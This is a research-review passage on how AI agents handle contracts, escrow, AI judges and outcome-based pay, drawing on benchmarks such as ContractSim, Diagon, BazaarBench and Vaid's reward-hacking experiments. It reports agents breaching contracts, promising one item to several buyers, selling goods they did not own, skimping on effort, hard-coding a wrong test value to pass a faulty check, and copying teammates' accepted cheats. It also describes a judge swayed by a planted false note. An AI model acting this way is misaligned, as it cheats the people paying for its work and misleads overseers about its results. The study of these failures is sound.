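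The difference was in how agents handled what the contracts left out. Under both forms, contracts covered an average of about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed four chips from each other and had to arrange the rest during play. Agents with code contracts proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4, while agents with contracts in words proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. Agents often treated an incomplete contract as if it were complete. When they turned down a further deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time if it was in words, compared with 74% if it was in code.

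This doesn't show that code itself is better than English, because the code version also gave both agents a short list to check and approve. In the other version, they had to work from the whole conversation, including offers they had rejected. In one sample negotiation, the agents got the colours of several squares wrong before correcting them. A short list in plain English, approved by both sides, might have worked as well as code, but Wyse and colleagues did not test one.

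Enforcement helped most where cooperation was poor without it. Across all board types, code-enforced contracts raised the share of games in which both players finished. The share rose from 26% to 68% for the smaller Qwen model and from 43% to 76% for GPT-4.1. For Llama Maverick, it was 95% without a contract and 94% with a code-enforced one.

A contract in code also protected agents from unreliable partners. When the smaller Qwen model moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it kept 6 promises and broke 96. Qwen averaged 52 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3. With a code contract, Qwen averaged 65 and GPT-4.1 averaged 49, so even Qwen did better than when it was breaking its promises.

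### Paying a partner for reaching the goal

The third contract in CT-Bench is the closest to an outcome-based contract. Each player can agree to give the other up to 20 points if it reaches its own goal, and software transfers the points at the end. This contract barely helped. Across all boards, both players finished in 62% of games, compared with 60% without a contract.

The reward gave players a reason to help but did not oblige them to hand over any chips. Each chip is worth 5 points at the end, so a player who supplies two gives up 10 points, and a 10-point reward only makes up for that loss. Some players controlled the last squares before the goal and could finish first, then refuse to help. They broke 30% of their promises at those squares without the reward and 21% with it.

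The contract also allowed very uneven bargains. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one side. In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player demanded 20 points for help that required one red chip, worth 5 points, and settled for 18.

When agents could swap chips directly, those with the outcome payment reached 95% of the maximum joint score on boards where each needed the other, more than with any other contract. But agents without a contract reached 93%. A contract could add little because each side could already get the chips it needed immediately.

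### Simulated stakes and selfish instructions

Nobody lost real money in these experiments, and the instructions encouraged self-interest. ContractSim told agents to maximise their profit or private benefit and pointed out that a payment could be $0. CT-Bench told each agent that it was selfish and cared only about its own score. The breach rates therefore don't show how often agents would break contracts in ordinary use. But a business might well tell its agent to maximise profit and say nothing about keeping contracts, and ContractSim suggests that this omission matters.

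The lack of renegotiation also matters, because a real caterer facing a loss could ask for a higher price before walking out. A real customer who withheld the last payment might face a lawsuit or a bad review.

Even the subject of the contract affected how often some models broke it. Sajja and Zimmermann turned the catering game into contracts for hotel cleaning and for AI computing services, changing only the wording and the size of the sums. Averaged over both roles and all the benchmark partners, Claude Opus 5 was the first to break the contract in 32% of catering games and 57% of computing games. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 58% to 70%, while Gemini's hardly changed. A breach rate measured in one trade may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another, even when the incentives are identical.

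CT-Bench used older models, including GPT-4.1, and mostly paired each model with itself for one game per board. Repeating the GPT-4.1 games five times changed its finishing rate under natural-language contracts by 10 percentage points, but the ranking of the contracts stayed the same. Stronger models might notice gaps in a contract that these agents missed.

No replication of either experiment appears to have come out by early December 2026. The newest related work, *Empty Commitments* (2026), studies a different failure, in which an agent promises something it has no means of doing. Penalties for breach would not prevent this if the agent doesn't know what it can do.

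### Breaking a contract and gaming it

Breach is different from gaming, which often breaks no term of the contract. The customer that withheld its last payment breached the contract, and the caterer could see at once that the money was missing.

ContractSim gave agents little opportunity to game. The caterer has to follow fixed recipes, so it cannot save money by making a thinner pizza, and both sides see exactly how many dishes arrive. The deduction clause could have created an opportunity, because the customer can deduct the price of missing dishes only from the next payment and loses any amount above that. In the contract described earlier, the payment in week 9 is $1. If deduction were the only remedy, the caterer could leave out $18 worth of food in week 8 and lose only $1, without being in breach. The agents never had the chance to exploit this gap, because Sajja and Zimmermann dropped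 all contracts that had a deduction clause but no rollover clause after finding that 18 of the 60 no longer benefited both sides.

In CT-Bench, software can check whether a player has reached the goal, so agents had no third-party evaluator to mislead about the quality of their work. But the outcome payment has no baseline, so it does not account for whether the player could have finished without help. In the GPT-4.1 game, the stronger player asked for points if the other finished "with my assistance", but the code format records only whether the player finished. This made no difference on that board, where the weaker player could not finish alone. Agents still agreed to these payments on boards where both players could finish without help, and the one who opened the talks secured about 60% of the points.

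## AI agents judging work and releasing payment

CT-Bench's AI judge only had to decide whether a contract covered a move on a small board. An agent judging ordinary work has to decide whether a report or program is good enough, usually without an answer key. In the simplest arrangement, the agent that pays for the work also judges it.

### A market where payers judge the work

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, built a market in which 25 AI agents hire one another. The agents ran on five inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, and each had one of five skills, such as data science or coding. The tasks came from existing benchmarks, so the researchers could score every piece of work, but the agents never saw the scores. Each round went as follows:

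1. Every agent receives tasks from its user and offers them to the others. It cannot do them itself.
2. Other agents submit secret bids, each with a price and a plan.
3. The payer chooses a bid after looking at the price, the plan and the bidder's record.
4. The contractor does the work at its own expense and decides how powerful a model to use.
5. The payer inspects the work and pays between half the bid and all of it.
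6. The market adds the payment to both agents' records.

Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. The main experiments lasted 24 rounds, and the researchers ran each one ten times.

Suppose a contractor bids $10 for work that costs it $6. However good the work is, the payer can pay only the $5 minimum, which saves the payer $5 and leaves the contractor with a $1 loss. The only deterrent is the payer's record, which future bidders can see.

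The market still did better than a version in which agents did their own tasks. The work was of higher quality, wealth was more evenly spread, and each completed task produced 1.58 times as much surplus (the quality-adjusted value of the work minus the cost of computing). Some of the gain probably came from matching tasks to skills, but Liu and colleagues compared the two systems as wholes, so they cannot say how much.

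Payers recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but they were poor at judging anything in between. For work that scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. A narrow range of scores weakens any correlation, but a contractor that could raise its score from 0.1 to 0.4 would still have had little reason to do so. Payers also misjudged some better work, paying less than 95% of the bid for 14% of the work that scored at least 0.5.

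Agents that paid a larger share of the bids they accepted ended up richer (correlation 0.44). Liu and colleagues conclude that the market eventually marginalizes agents that pay unfairly or inaccurately. This is plausible, since bidders could see who paid badly. But the agents ran on different models, and a better model may both judge work more accurately and earn more as a contractor.

In Diagon, telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce underpayment, whereas in ContractSim a sentence or two of instruction sharply reduced breaches. One possible reason is that ContractSim's customers knew exactly what they owed, while an honest payer in Diagon can misjudge the work and underpay. Diagon's rules also allow a payer to pay only half the bid.

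Liu and colleagues also showed each agent which model family its partners belonged to. Trade between families fell sharply, the largest effect of any change they tested, and neither quality nor wealth improved. An agent that prefers its own family passes over outsiders who might do the job better or more cheaply. In a separate test, they replaced agents six times as fast, and both quality and wealth fell. Agents had less time to build a record or benefit from one, although the faster turnover changed other things too.

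### Escrow and the choice of verifier

A payer that judges the work has a conflict of interest, because it keeps whatever it decides not to pay. Several payment systems for AI agents try to remove this conflict with escrow, in which a program holds the money until a verifier approves the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this on Ethereum, a public blockchain that can run programs.

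The payer creates a job, names a verifier and a deadline, and puts the price in escrow. The contractor submits a reference to the finished work. If the verifier approves the work, the program pays the contractor, and if the verifier rejects it, the program refunds the payer. There is no process for disputing the verdict. If the verifier hasn't given a verdict by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the payer.

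The payer chooses the verifier, which can be an AI agent, a program or the payer itself. A payer that names itself can reject good work and recover all its money, so the contractor has less protection than in Diagon, where the contractor always gets half.

The standard's sample code allows the verifier a fee, which comes out of the escrow only when the verifier approves the work. With a 5% fee on a $100 job, the verifier earns $5 for approving and nothing for rejecting. A verifier that wants the same payer to appoint it again also has a reason to reject work that the payer would rather not pay for. Neither incentive depends on the quality of the work. A developers' forum thread, *ERC-8183*, describes one verification service, still on a test network, that replaced its percentage fee with a fixed fee per evaluation. A fixed fee removes the bias towards approval if the verifier earns it for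 either verdict.

The standard also gives a verifier no way to report that it cannot judge a job. Developers in the same thread discuss a verifier that rated its confidence "insufficient" and approved the work anyway. They were considering adding an option to abstain.

Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious verifier can approve or reject whatever it likes, and suggest using reputation or deposits for valuable jobs. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a study of payment systems for agents, calculates how large a deposit would have to be. If one wrongful approval is worth $1,000 to whoever arranges it, and the verifier has a 20% chance of losing its deposit for it, the deposit must exceed $5,000 ($1,000 divided by 0.20). Deposits don't prevent honest mistakes, and for subjective work there may be no way to prove that an approval was wrongful, so the chance of a penalty could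 be close to zero.

### How much use these systems have had

ERC-8183 grew out of the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system run by the blockchain platform Virtuals. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a security survey also called *SoK*, describe that protocol's four phases: two agents sign an agreement, the system holds the payment and the work in escrow, a specialised agent evaluates the work, and the system releases or returns the payment. They report that ERC-8183 had only limited use by early 2026.

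The older protocol has had more activity, though how much of it was real trade is unclear. RNWY's *Virtuals ACP Agent Rankings*, an outside count from blockchain records, found that payers had created 3.23 million jobs by March 2026. The count doesn't show how many of those jobs contractors finished. Only 2,091 addresses had worked as contractors, and one of them accounted for more than 1.38 million jobs.

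Virtuals reported 1.77 million completed jobs by February 2026, according to *The Machine as Buyer* (Vaughn, 2026). Vaughn points out that the platform also pays $1 million a month to agents that generate revenue, which can make simulated trade profitable. An owner with two agents could manipulate the metric by having one hire the other and collecting the reward, but nobody has shown how common this is.

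Reputation seemed to help in Diagon, where every agent traded often and the market recorded every payment. Records of real agents are much sparser. ERC-8183 recommends a separate registry, ERC-8004, for tracking reputation. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined about 34,000 agents in that registry and found that roughly 95% were inactive. Sun and colleagues read 219 feedback documents from the registry, and none contained an identifier for the job it was about, so a payer cannot tell whether the feedback relates to any actual work.

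A record of approved jobs has a similar weakness. The blockchain shows that a verifier approved a job, but not whether the work was good. It has no independent check like the one household surveys gave Gavi.

### How accurate AI judges are

The best AI judges are very good at spotting correct answers but less good at matching human preferences. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. In one test, the models had to pick the correct answer from a pair, for example in mathematics or coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 96% of the time and the weakest model 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

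In another test, judges had to pick which of two answers human experts had preferred. The best judges agreed with the experts about 85% of the time, excluding ties. No judge scored above 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Some of the shortfall may reflect differences of taste, but a contractor whose work was rejected for that reason would still lose its payment.

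Norman and colleagues also measured two well-known biases. Earlier research had found that AI judges favoured longer answers, but all 21 models were almost indifferent to length. Many still favoured an answer because of its position. The worst was Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in one position in about 69% of comparisons. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the figure should have been 50%. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so asking a judge twice is a poor way to check it.

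A judge's rank also depended heavily on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 at matching human preferences and twentieth at identifying correct answers. Anyone choosing a verifier therefore needs test results for the kind of work the contract covers.

These tests compare two answers, while a verifier in an escrow system usually sees one piece of work and has to accept or reject it. Sun and colleagues tested accept-or-reject judgments on 120 existing answers to users' requests, which people had already rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They counted the 48 answers rated 3 or 4 as acceptable. Fourteen models judged the answers without seeing the ratings, and the researchers ran each verdict through ERC-8183's escrow code.

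The table gives results for four models from one family. The last column is the $10 price multiplied by how much good work raises the chance of payment, assuming that bad work costs the contractor nothing.

| Judge | Bad answers approved (of 72) | Acceptable answers not approved (of 48) | Most that good work can cost on a $10 job before bad work pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 | $1.25 |
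| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 | $2.57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 | $3.40 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 | $2.57 |

With the 9B model as verifier, acceptable work has a 60% chance of payment and bad work a 26% chance. On a $10 job, acceptable work therefore earns $3.40 more on average. If it costs the contractor $5 more to produce, bad work is more profitable. Qwen3.6 Plus approved the fewest bad answers, but it also rejected more than half the acceptable ones, so it gives the contractor no more reason to do good work than the 4B model does.

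The figures are based on helpfulness ratings rather than contracts, and some of the "errors" concern answers near the boundary, where people might disagree too. The models in the table are also much weaker than the best available. Stronger judges would probably raise the amounts in the last column, but Norman and colleagues' results suggest that the increase would be larger for work with a right answer than for matters of preference.

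Judges sometimes gave no verdict. GLM-5.3 failed to produce a usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it reached its output limit while reasoning. Under ERC-8183, the contractor then goes unpaid, however good the work is. The escrow code carried out all 3,840 simulated payments and refunds according to the verdicts.

### Adding judges and giving them more evidence

Using several judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues paired Qwen3.5 9B with a Google model, Gemma 4 E4B, and required both to approve. Gemma never voted against any of Qwen's 19 wrongful approvals. The total fell to 17 only because Gemma gave no usable vote in two cases.

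Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, reduced wrongful approvals to 13 when all three models had to approve, but the panel also rejected more acceptable work. When two votes were enough, wrongful approvals rose to 34 because Ministral approved so much of the work.

A formula shows how shared errors limit the value of a panel. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*, averaging their votes reduces random error by as much as this number of independent judges would:

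*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are worth 1.75 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

Another remedy is to let the judge gather its own evidence, for example by running a program instead of reading a description of it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of these systems, finds that they improve on ordinary AI judges unevenly. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly. But it had also received a false note, supposedly from an expert, suggesting that the job had failed, and it rejected the work. It scored the work 0.70, while a judge that had not seen the note scored it 0.99. *Grounded but Not Immune* also cites research showing that models prefer their own output, which is a reason to choose a verifier that runs on a different model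 from the contractor.

### Letting a program decide

Some work doesn't need a judge because a program can check it. Sun and colleagues built test cases around a simple task, computing a document's digital fingerprint. The escrow paid for all 12 bad submissions designed to get through when it relied on the verifier's approval alone, and for none of them when a program checked the fingerprint. Contractors still went unpaid for good work if the verifier failed to run the program. When the researchers let contractors run it themselves, the escrow paid for all 16 good submissions. A draft standard, the IETF's *Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols* (2026), would similarly release payment on evidence that a machine can check.

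Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, extend this idea to jobs with many steps. The two sides write their agreement in a formal language, as clauses that must hold throughout the job and a goal that triggers payment when met. The contractor's agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which holds the escrow and controls every tool the agent can use. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action cannot break a clause. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, as with the solution to a sudoku.

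Their example is a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agency commits at most €2,000 of the family's money, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model, which both sides choose in advance along with its instructions.

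The goal is a granted visa and a confirmed booking for each of nights 1, 2 and 3. If the agency's agent proves that the goal has been met, the Airlock pays the agency €300 from escrow without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the €300.

Ciliberto and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to serve the agency's interests and also receives a fraudulent email:

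| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Blocked, because the hotel has no rating |
| Get the Belvedere rated, then ask for a better rating | 5 both times |
| Book the Aurora, rated 8, for night 1 at €900 | Booked |
| Send the passport to an address given in the email | Blocked, because the address is not the consulate's |
| Claim the €300 while the visa is pending | Blocked |
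| Claim the €300 after booking all three nights and getting the visa | Paid |

Each proof has to cover every result that the tool's description allows. After the Aurora booking, €1,100 of the €2,000 budget is left. If the agent wants a room at up to €600 for the second night, it has to prove that the total stays within budget even if the hotel charges the full €600. It doesn't have to plan the third night yet, but it could have only €500 left to spend on it.

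Under this arrangement, the family cannot withhold the last payment, which customers in ContractSim often did, and the agency cannot collect early. Neither has to trust the other's agent, because the clauses hold even if that agent is malicious, but both must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does.

### Whether the formal goal is what the payer wanted

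A proof shows that the agency met the goal as written. The travel goal doesn't name a destination or require the three hotels to be in the same town. It also gives the agency no reason to save money. If a hotel with a rating of 7 pays commission, the agency can book it for all three nights at €650 a night, even if a better hotel nearby costs €200. The proofs would all be valid, and the agency would collect its €300. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example, in which a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match.

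They suggest using another AI agent to draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and look for outcomes that the payer would reject even though they satisfy the contract. The family might see a sample trip with hotels in three different countries and add a clause about location. This could catch many mistakes before signing, but only those that the drafting agent looks for and the family recognises.

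For the hotel ratings, fixing the AI model, its instructions and the recorded answer stops the agency from asking repeatedly until it gets a higher rating, but it also preserves any error in the first rating. The proof establishes only that the recorded rating is at least 7. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the model could give a good rating, based on a hotel's description, to a hotel that guests would dislike. They recommend testing the model on borderline and misleading examples, and agreeing in advance on what evidence it sees and when new evidence justifies another rating.

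The two sides also have to agree on what the records mean. "Booked" could mean that the hotel once confirmed the room or that the hotel is still holding it. Under the first meaning, the agency could collect payment even after the hotel cancelled.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved their guarantees and checked the proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. They have not yet tested how often such contracts capture what people want, or whether agents can find the proofs in time. In the travel example, most proofs are simple arithmetic or a check of a short list. With a more complicated goal, an honest contractor could finish the work but lose its payment because it failed to find the proof before the deadline.

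## AI agents choosing tasks, limiting effort and meeting targets

Checking finished work, whether with a proof or an AI judge, doesn't stop a contractor from accepting only easy jobs or skimping on hard ones. In experiments from 2026, AI agents manipulated metrics and, when told to maximise profit, skimped on effort. It is less clear whether they can pick out the easy jobs, because the models in the main study were poor at predicting which tasks they would fail.

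### Forecasting which tasks will succeed

A contractor can cream only if it knows which cases are likely to produce a paid result. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict this for their own work. It used 93 real bug reports from open-source software projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. Six models read each report and estimated their chance of fixing the bug in one attempt and the number of tokens they would need.

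| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

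All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31. The success figures come from runs in which the models had tools to run tests and revise their fixes, but the request for a forecast didn't mention these tools, which may explain part of the error. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 37 with such tools and only 24 without them, so its modest forecasts may have been reasonable if it expected to work without them.

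A model whose forecasts are wrong on average could still cream, or pick the easier tasks, if it knew which tasks were harder. Fradkin and Krishnan therefore compared each model's forecasts with a baseline that used the model's overall success rate as the forecast for every task. Only the two Claude models beat that baseline, and only slightly.

Showing the models their record on other tasks helped a little. Their average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual rate of 79.0%. But their forecasts were still slightly less accurate than giving the overall success rate for every task. The models had learned roughly how often they succeed, but not much about which tasks they would fail.

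Fradkin and Krishnan also simulated what these errors would cost in an auction. A model won a task if its bid was below a random price limit of up to $1. It then received that limit if it succeeded and paid a $2 penalty if it failed. Before computing costs, a model that estimates its chance of success at 93% needs at least $0.15 to break even, while one that estimates it at 63% needs $1.16, which is above the highest possible limit. Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although both could solve the same share of tasks. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 per task on average, but would have earned $0.385 with perfect predictions of which tasks it could solve. Showing models their record did not raise average profits.

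When agents misjudge their own abilities, work can go to the wrong contractor. In a small trial market, the six models competed for 50 tasks and solved 29 in one run and 23 in another. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more tasks and often failed them.

Better forecasts could help payers in a market like this by letting them send each task to the cheapest agent able to do it. If the payer offers one price per result, they also help the contractor cream, meaning accept only the tasks it expects to complete. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 75 of the 93 tasks. If it had identified and refused the other 18, its record would have shown 75 successes out of 75, though it would have fixed no more bugs.

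Competition may favour agents that understand their own skills better. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a market in which agents bid for jobs or spent time training. Agents prompted to assess their own skills, watch their rivals and plan ahead won 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts. The prompt combined all three instructions, so the result doesn't show how much self-assessment contributed.

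The company running an agent could also make the forecasts itself. Carter and Whitworth built a rough forecast of who would find work from data on 528 people, and a company with thousands of completed jobs could probably do better. The models MarketBench tested are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may forecast better. MarketBench therefore doesn't rule out creaming by AI contractors. It also doesn't show whether agents would choose to cream, because the models it tested couldn't refuse hard tasks to improve their records.

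### Parking with a cheap model

An AI contractor can park a case by accepting it and then using a cheap model or very few tokens. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analysed when this pays. The payer sees the quality of the work but not the model or the number of tokens behind it, and gives the contractor a share *a* of the work's value. Quality is the percentage of questions answered correctly:

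quality = *M* × (1 − *e*^(−*kx*))

Here *x* is the number of tokens, *M* is the best the model can do with unlimited tokens, and *k* is how quickly it gets there. Each extra token adds less than the one before. The contractor stops when its share of the next token's benefit no longer covers that token's cost, *c*. The first token adds about *M* × *k*, so the contractor uses a model only if its share exceeds

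*t* = *c* / (*M* × *k*)

Sreenivas and Larson call this the activation threshold. Above it, the contractor maximizes profit by using just enough tokens to produce a quality of *M* × (1 − *t*/*a*), and the payer keeps a fraction 1 − *a* of the value.

Suppose a cheap model has a ceiling of 60 and a threshold of 0.04, and a better model has a ceiling of 90 and a threshold of 0.09. Each point of quality is worth 1 to the payer. The table shows what a profit-maximising contractor would do.

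| Contractor's share | Model it uses | Quality | Payer keeps | Contractor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Cheap | 48.0 | 38.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | Cheap | 52.0 | 36.4 | 10.8 |
| 0.40 | Cheap | 54.0 | 32.4 | 16.1 |
| About 0.416 | Better | 70.5 | 41.2 | 16.9 |

If the payer could insist on the better model, the best share to offer the contractor would be 0.30, and the payer would keep 44.1. But at that share the contractor earns 10.8 with the cheap model and 9.1 with the better one, so it uses the cheap one. The payer has to raise the share to about 0.416 before the contractor switches. The payer still keeps more than the 38.4 it would get from the best contract for the cheap model.

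The payer has to get this share almost exactly right. At a share of 0.41, the contractor still uses the cheap model, and the payer keeps only 31.9. Adding a fixed fee wouldn't help because the contractor would receive it whichever model it used.

Sreenivas and Larson assume that all the tasks under a contract are similar. If they aren't, a single share can lead to parking. For example, if each token raises quality only a fifth as much on harder tasks, the cheap model's threshold for those tasks is 0.20 instead of 0.04, and a contractor with a share of 0.20 would spend no tokens on them.

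Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formula to six small open models. On maths problems, the two Llama models had ceilings of 50% and 82%, and the larger one cost four times as much per token. The formula predicted that a contractor would switch to the larger model when its share of the work's value reached 0.367, and a program that learned by trial and error switched at 0.409. For another pair, the more capable model would not have been worth using even if the contractor had kept the whole value. Because Sreenivas and Larson chose the token prices, mostly to make a switch occur, these thresholds don't show what real payers should offer.

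They also had three larger AI models act as the contractor and choose between the two Llama models. They gave each contractor the costs and its last 20 decisions, and told it to maximise profit. All three chose the better model more often as their share rose, as the theory predicts. Two also used it more than was profitable at low shares, but all three bought too few tokens to maximise their own profit. A payer could therefore get even less effort than the theory predicts.

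Paying for quality can also work as intended. In a market simulated by Chiu and colleagues, agents spent more time training and payers got more value when pay rose with quality than when fees were flat. But the simulation measured quality perfectly, which removes the main opportunity for gaming.

### Sales targets and double promises

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied what AI agents do when they have to meet a numerical target. They built a simulated second-hand marketplace in which 100 agents bought and sold goods for their users. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied the market and gave a different model control of 20 of the agents for another week. They tested five models in three such markets.

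The ordinary instructions told agents to describe goods truthfully and list only what they owned. One version also required the 20 agents to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. That version also set payment deadlines and limits on purchase prices, so the effect may not come from the targets alone.

| | Ordinary instructions | With targets and deadlines |
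|---|---|---|
| Deals committed | 1,457 | 1,921 |
| Attempts to promise one item to several buyers | 71 | 107 |
| Double promises carried through | 58 | 95 |
| Agents that met both targets | 7% | 12% |

All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers more often when they had targets. The rate rose less, from about 4.9 attempts per 100 deals to 5.6, so more than half of the extra attempts came from the models making more deals.

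Some double promises may have been mistakes. The marketplace didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so a busy agent could lose track of what it had promised. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 made 16 attempts, but Wang and colleagues found only six cases in which it considered a double promise in its recorded reasoning. In one case, it promised its only tablet to two buyers.

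The marketplace counted a sale as complete when both sides confirmed it, even if the item didn't exist. A payer that rewarded completed sales would have paid for some false ones. The experiment gave agents targets as instructions, with no payment attached, so the results don't show how much further agents would go for money.

In a third version, the instructions told agents to exploit other traders, for example by selling things they didn't own. Across the five models, the share of sellers' deals that went through even though the goods were missing or misdescribed rose from 15% to 33%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 14% to 55%, but for GPT-5.5 only from 13% to 16%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent.

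Most of that gain came from goods the sellers had never owned. Wang and colleagues recalculated earnings as if every buyer who inspected an item had noticed a problem and refused it. Average earnings were then about $18 under both sets of instructions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI contractors can also learn from each other how to get bad work accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents wrote programs and submitted them to visible tests. One test was always wrong, so every correct program failed it. If the test expected 7 when the correct answer was 8, for example, an agent could cheat by making its program return 7 in that one case. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

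Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. The table combines several of them, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A record of honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A record that included a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
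| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The second row is particularly relevant to performance clauses because its statement works like a payment trigger. It specified for agents what would count as success, without offering money or changing the ban on cheating.

Agents that saw the same cheat from a teammate were also much more likely to copy it if the record showed that the system had accepted it. But rejection did not prevent copying. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. One explanation is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the faulty test.

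When an honest agent warned about an unlabelled cheat in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated. With the same kind of warning, 82% cheated if the record showed that the system had already accepted the cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated by design. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

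Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time, but all the OpenAI models in the study cheated more after seeing one. GPT-5.6 Terra did so less often than Luna.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because no honest program could pass. A contractor that can earn its fee honestly has less reason to cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can start without a planted example. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which one of 100 agents found a flaw in the evaluation system, and others began to exploit it after learning about it through a shared library.

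A market that publishes approved work could spread cheating in the same way. Contractors need examples to learn what a payer wants, but each bad submission that a verifier approves also shows them what the verifier will miss.

### Customer service priced per resolution

Companies already pay for AI customer service by the result. Intercom, a software company, charges $0.99 per paid outcome for its AI agent Fin, with a base plan of $49 a month that includes 50 resolutions. Under the rules in Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped, or leaves after the answer without asking for more help. Intercom assumes that Fin solved the problem if the customer says nothing for 24 hours, so it also charges when a frustrated customer gives up.

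Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations. It satisfies 400 customers, 200 give up without saying so, and 400 ask for a person. Intercom counts the first two groups as 600 resolutions and, leaving aside the base plan, charges $0.99 for each, or $594 in total. The business therefore pays about $1.49 per satisfied customer.

The rules exclude some failures. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. But it does charge when Fin completes a procedure that the business has set up to end with a handover to staff, so it can now charge even if the customer's problem hasn't been solved.

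TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* quotes Craig Durr, an industry analyst, who says sellers have no agreed way to score outcomes. Prices are therefore hard to compare. TechTarget also points out that the company that chooses the measure also sends the invoice.

Customers have disputed these counts. James (2024), an employee of Intercom's competitor Zendesk, invited comments on a similar fee in a forum thread, *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*. One customer checked its data and said that people had simply left in about 60% of the conversations Zendesk counted as resolved. Another reported 2,100 resolutions in 30 days, but end users had confirmed only 401 of them. Zendesk's staff acknowledged that the company had been counting conversations in which the AI had not understood the request, and said they had corrected this.

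Later in the same thread, a customer who tested Zendesk's automatic email replies on about 100 requests said the AI had not resolved about 30% of them. One reason was the 72-hour limit. If someone asked for help on Thursday and the business's staff were too busy to reply until Monday, Zendesk could count the request as resolved by AI, even though a person still had to deal with it.

Intercom has had a dispute with a customer over charges for conversations in which staff step in to correct its AI, Fin. The customer, posting as bosbeest (2025), complained in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* that Intercom still counted these conversations as resolved by Fin. In May 2025, bosbeest wrote in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that Intercom had announced it would stop charging for them, but in June reported that Intercom was going back on this. Intercom's pricing rules still allow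 the charge if the person talking to Fin hasn't asked for more help before a member of staff joins.

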